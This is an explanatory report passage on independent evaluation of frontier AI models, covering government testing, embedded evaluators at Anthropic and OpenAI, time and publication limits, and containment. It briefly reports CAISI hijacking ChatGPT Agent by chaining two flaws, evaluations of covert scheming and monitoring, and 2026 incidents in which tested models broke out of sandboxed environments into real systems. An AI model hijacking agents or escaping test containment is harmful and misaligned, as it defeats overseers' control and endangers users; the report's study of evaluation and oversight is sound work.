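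Governments also test models, under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws and at first thought nobody could exploit them. After further analysis, it combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent and took control in about half of its attempts. An attacker could then have impersonated the user on other websites.

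CAISI needed time, but not the weights, to find this fault. If it had stopped after its first analysis, it would have reported that the flaws were harmless.

Government testers can also see information that developers hesitate to show a private evaluator. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. But governments may have other priorities. In 2025 the US government refocused CAISI on national security, including flaws in rival countries' AI systems.

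### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies have since signed agreements, but the terms differ considerably.

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Not knowing the architecture probably makes white-box tests harder, because an evaluator normally needs to know something about a model's structure to interpret its internal signals. METR seems better placed to examine how Anthropic trains, monitors and uses its models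 than to study what happens inside them.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluator, and not all evaluators will get these terms. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, is to monitor training and help with debugging. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a contractor's than an auditor's. The table compares the other two agreements with METR's at Anthropic.

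| Evaluator | Subject | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, privileged information or architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo can interview and can withhold information for security or commercial reasons | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
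| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results about models that only OpenAI uses |

Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues it falls well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar complaint and adds that OpenAI can often approve the evaluators' team members. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism.

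In OpenAI's defence, it described the agreements as a first phase. In a blog post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data. Companies also have reason to be careful about whom they let in, because an evaluator who works for several developers could carry one company's methods to another, even unintentionally.

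An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the remaining staff may be more cautious with evaluators unless OpenAI tells them clearly what they can share.

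### Version and time

An evaluator who sends questions over the internet can't easily tell which model is answering. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 received both early versions and the final release candidates. This is good practice, because a late change can introduce or remove a fault.

Developers can't easily give evaluators both time for a long test and the final version of a model. A model may change considerably over 20 business days, but if the developer waits until it is finished, a long test delays the release. Evaluators could use an early version for slow, exploratory work and then repeat the most important tests on the final one. Someone would still have to confirm that customers received this final version, as the Huawei centre in Banbury tried to do for telecoms software.

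In practice, evaluators have often had much less than 20 days. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, a tester can run existing tests but has little time to design new ones or repeat those that go wrong.

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack was also short. According to Mother Jones, the three investigators had two days on site at first and eventually six in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Access to more records would not have helped them much without more time to read them.

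### Publication and payment

A developer that cannot change a finding may still be able to keep it from the public. The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had no right to approve the final text. METR considered this an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until the companies approved the use of their private information, they could withdraw without a public announcement. They could also remove private details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions.

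METR publicly admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not defend firmly and that had little bearing on the main assessment. This shows that an evaluator can depend on a company even without taking its money.

The terms have improved since then, but unevenly. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring system in 2026 but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. At Anthropic, METR can now say that it disagrees with a redaction without revealing what the company removed.

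That right is useful, but it doesn't restore the missing evidence. In November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Readers learned the broad conclusion but not all the figures they would need to check it. (Anthropic arranged this study separately from the embedded evaluations.)

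Payment also puts pressure on evaluators. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Donations can replace fees, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Smaller evaluators may find it harder to raise donations.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, for its evaluation work. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This rule would exclude some competent firms, but it would remove one reason for evaluators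 to be lenient.

The developer also chooses the evaluator in all these arrangements. As with American voting-machine laboratories, a separate body could assign and pay the evaluators, but developers would have to agree to let in evaluators they had not chosen.

### The evaluator's duty to contain the model

An evaluator who never holds the weights can still let a model cause harm. To test how well a model can hack, evaluators give it hacking tools and often switch off its safeguards. They then have it attack practice targets on computers that are supposed to have no connection to the outside world.

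Some of these barriers failed in 2026, including those in the outside partner's test environments from which Claude models entered real computer systems. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the limits of a test. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the tests' setup combined with the models' growing abilities.

The division of work may make such mistakes more likely. The developer knows what the model can do but may not have inspected the practice network, while the evaluator knows the network but may not expect an unreleased model to find a way out. Before each test, someone who did not build the environment could try to reach the internet from inside it. During the test, the developer could monitor the model and stop it if it contacted an address outside the agreed list.

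Evaluators also have to guard their logins and results. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. The key worked only for models that were already public, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing an evaluator's security before giving it access. The developer has the strongest reason to do this, but it could also use a strict assessment to exclude an evaluator it dislikes. If an independent body set the standard and did the inspection, a developer would find it harder to turn away a critic on security grounds.
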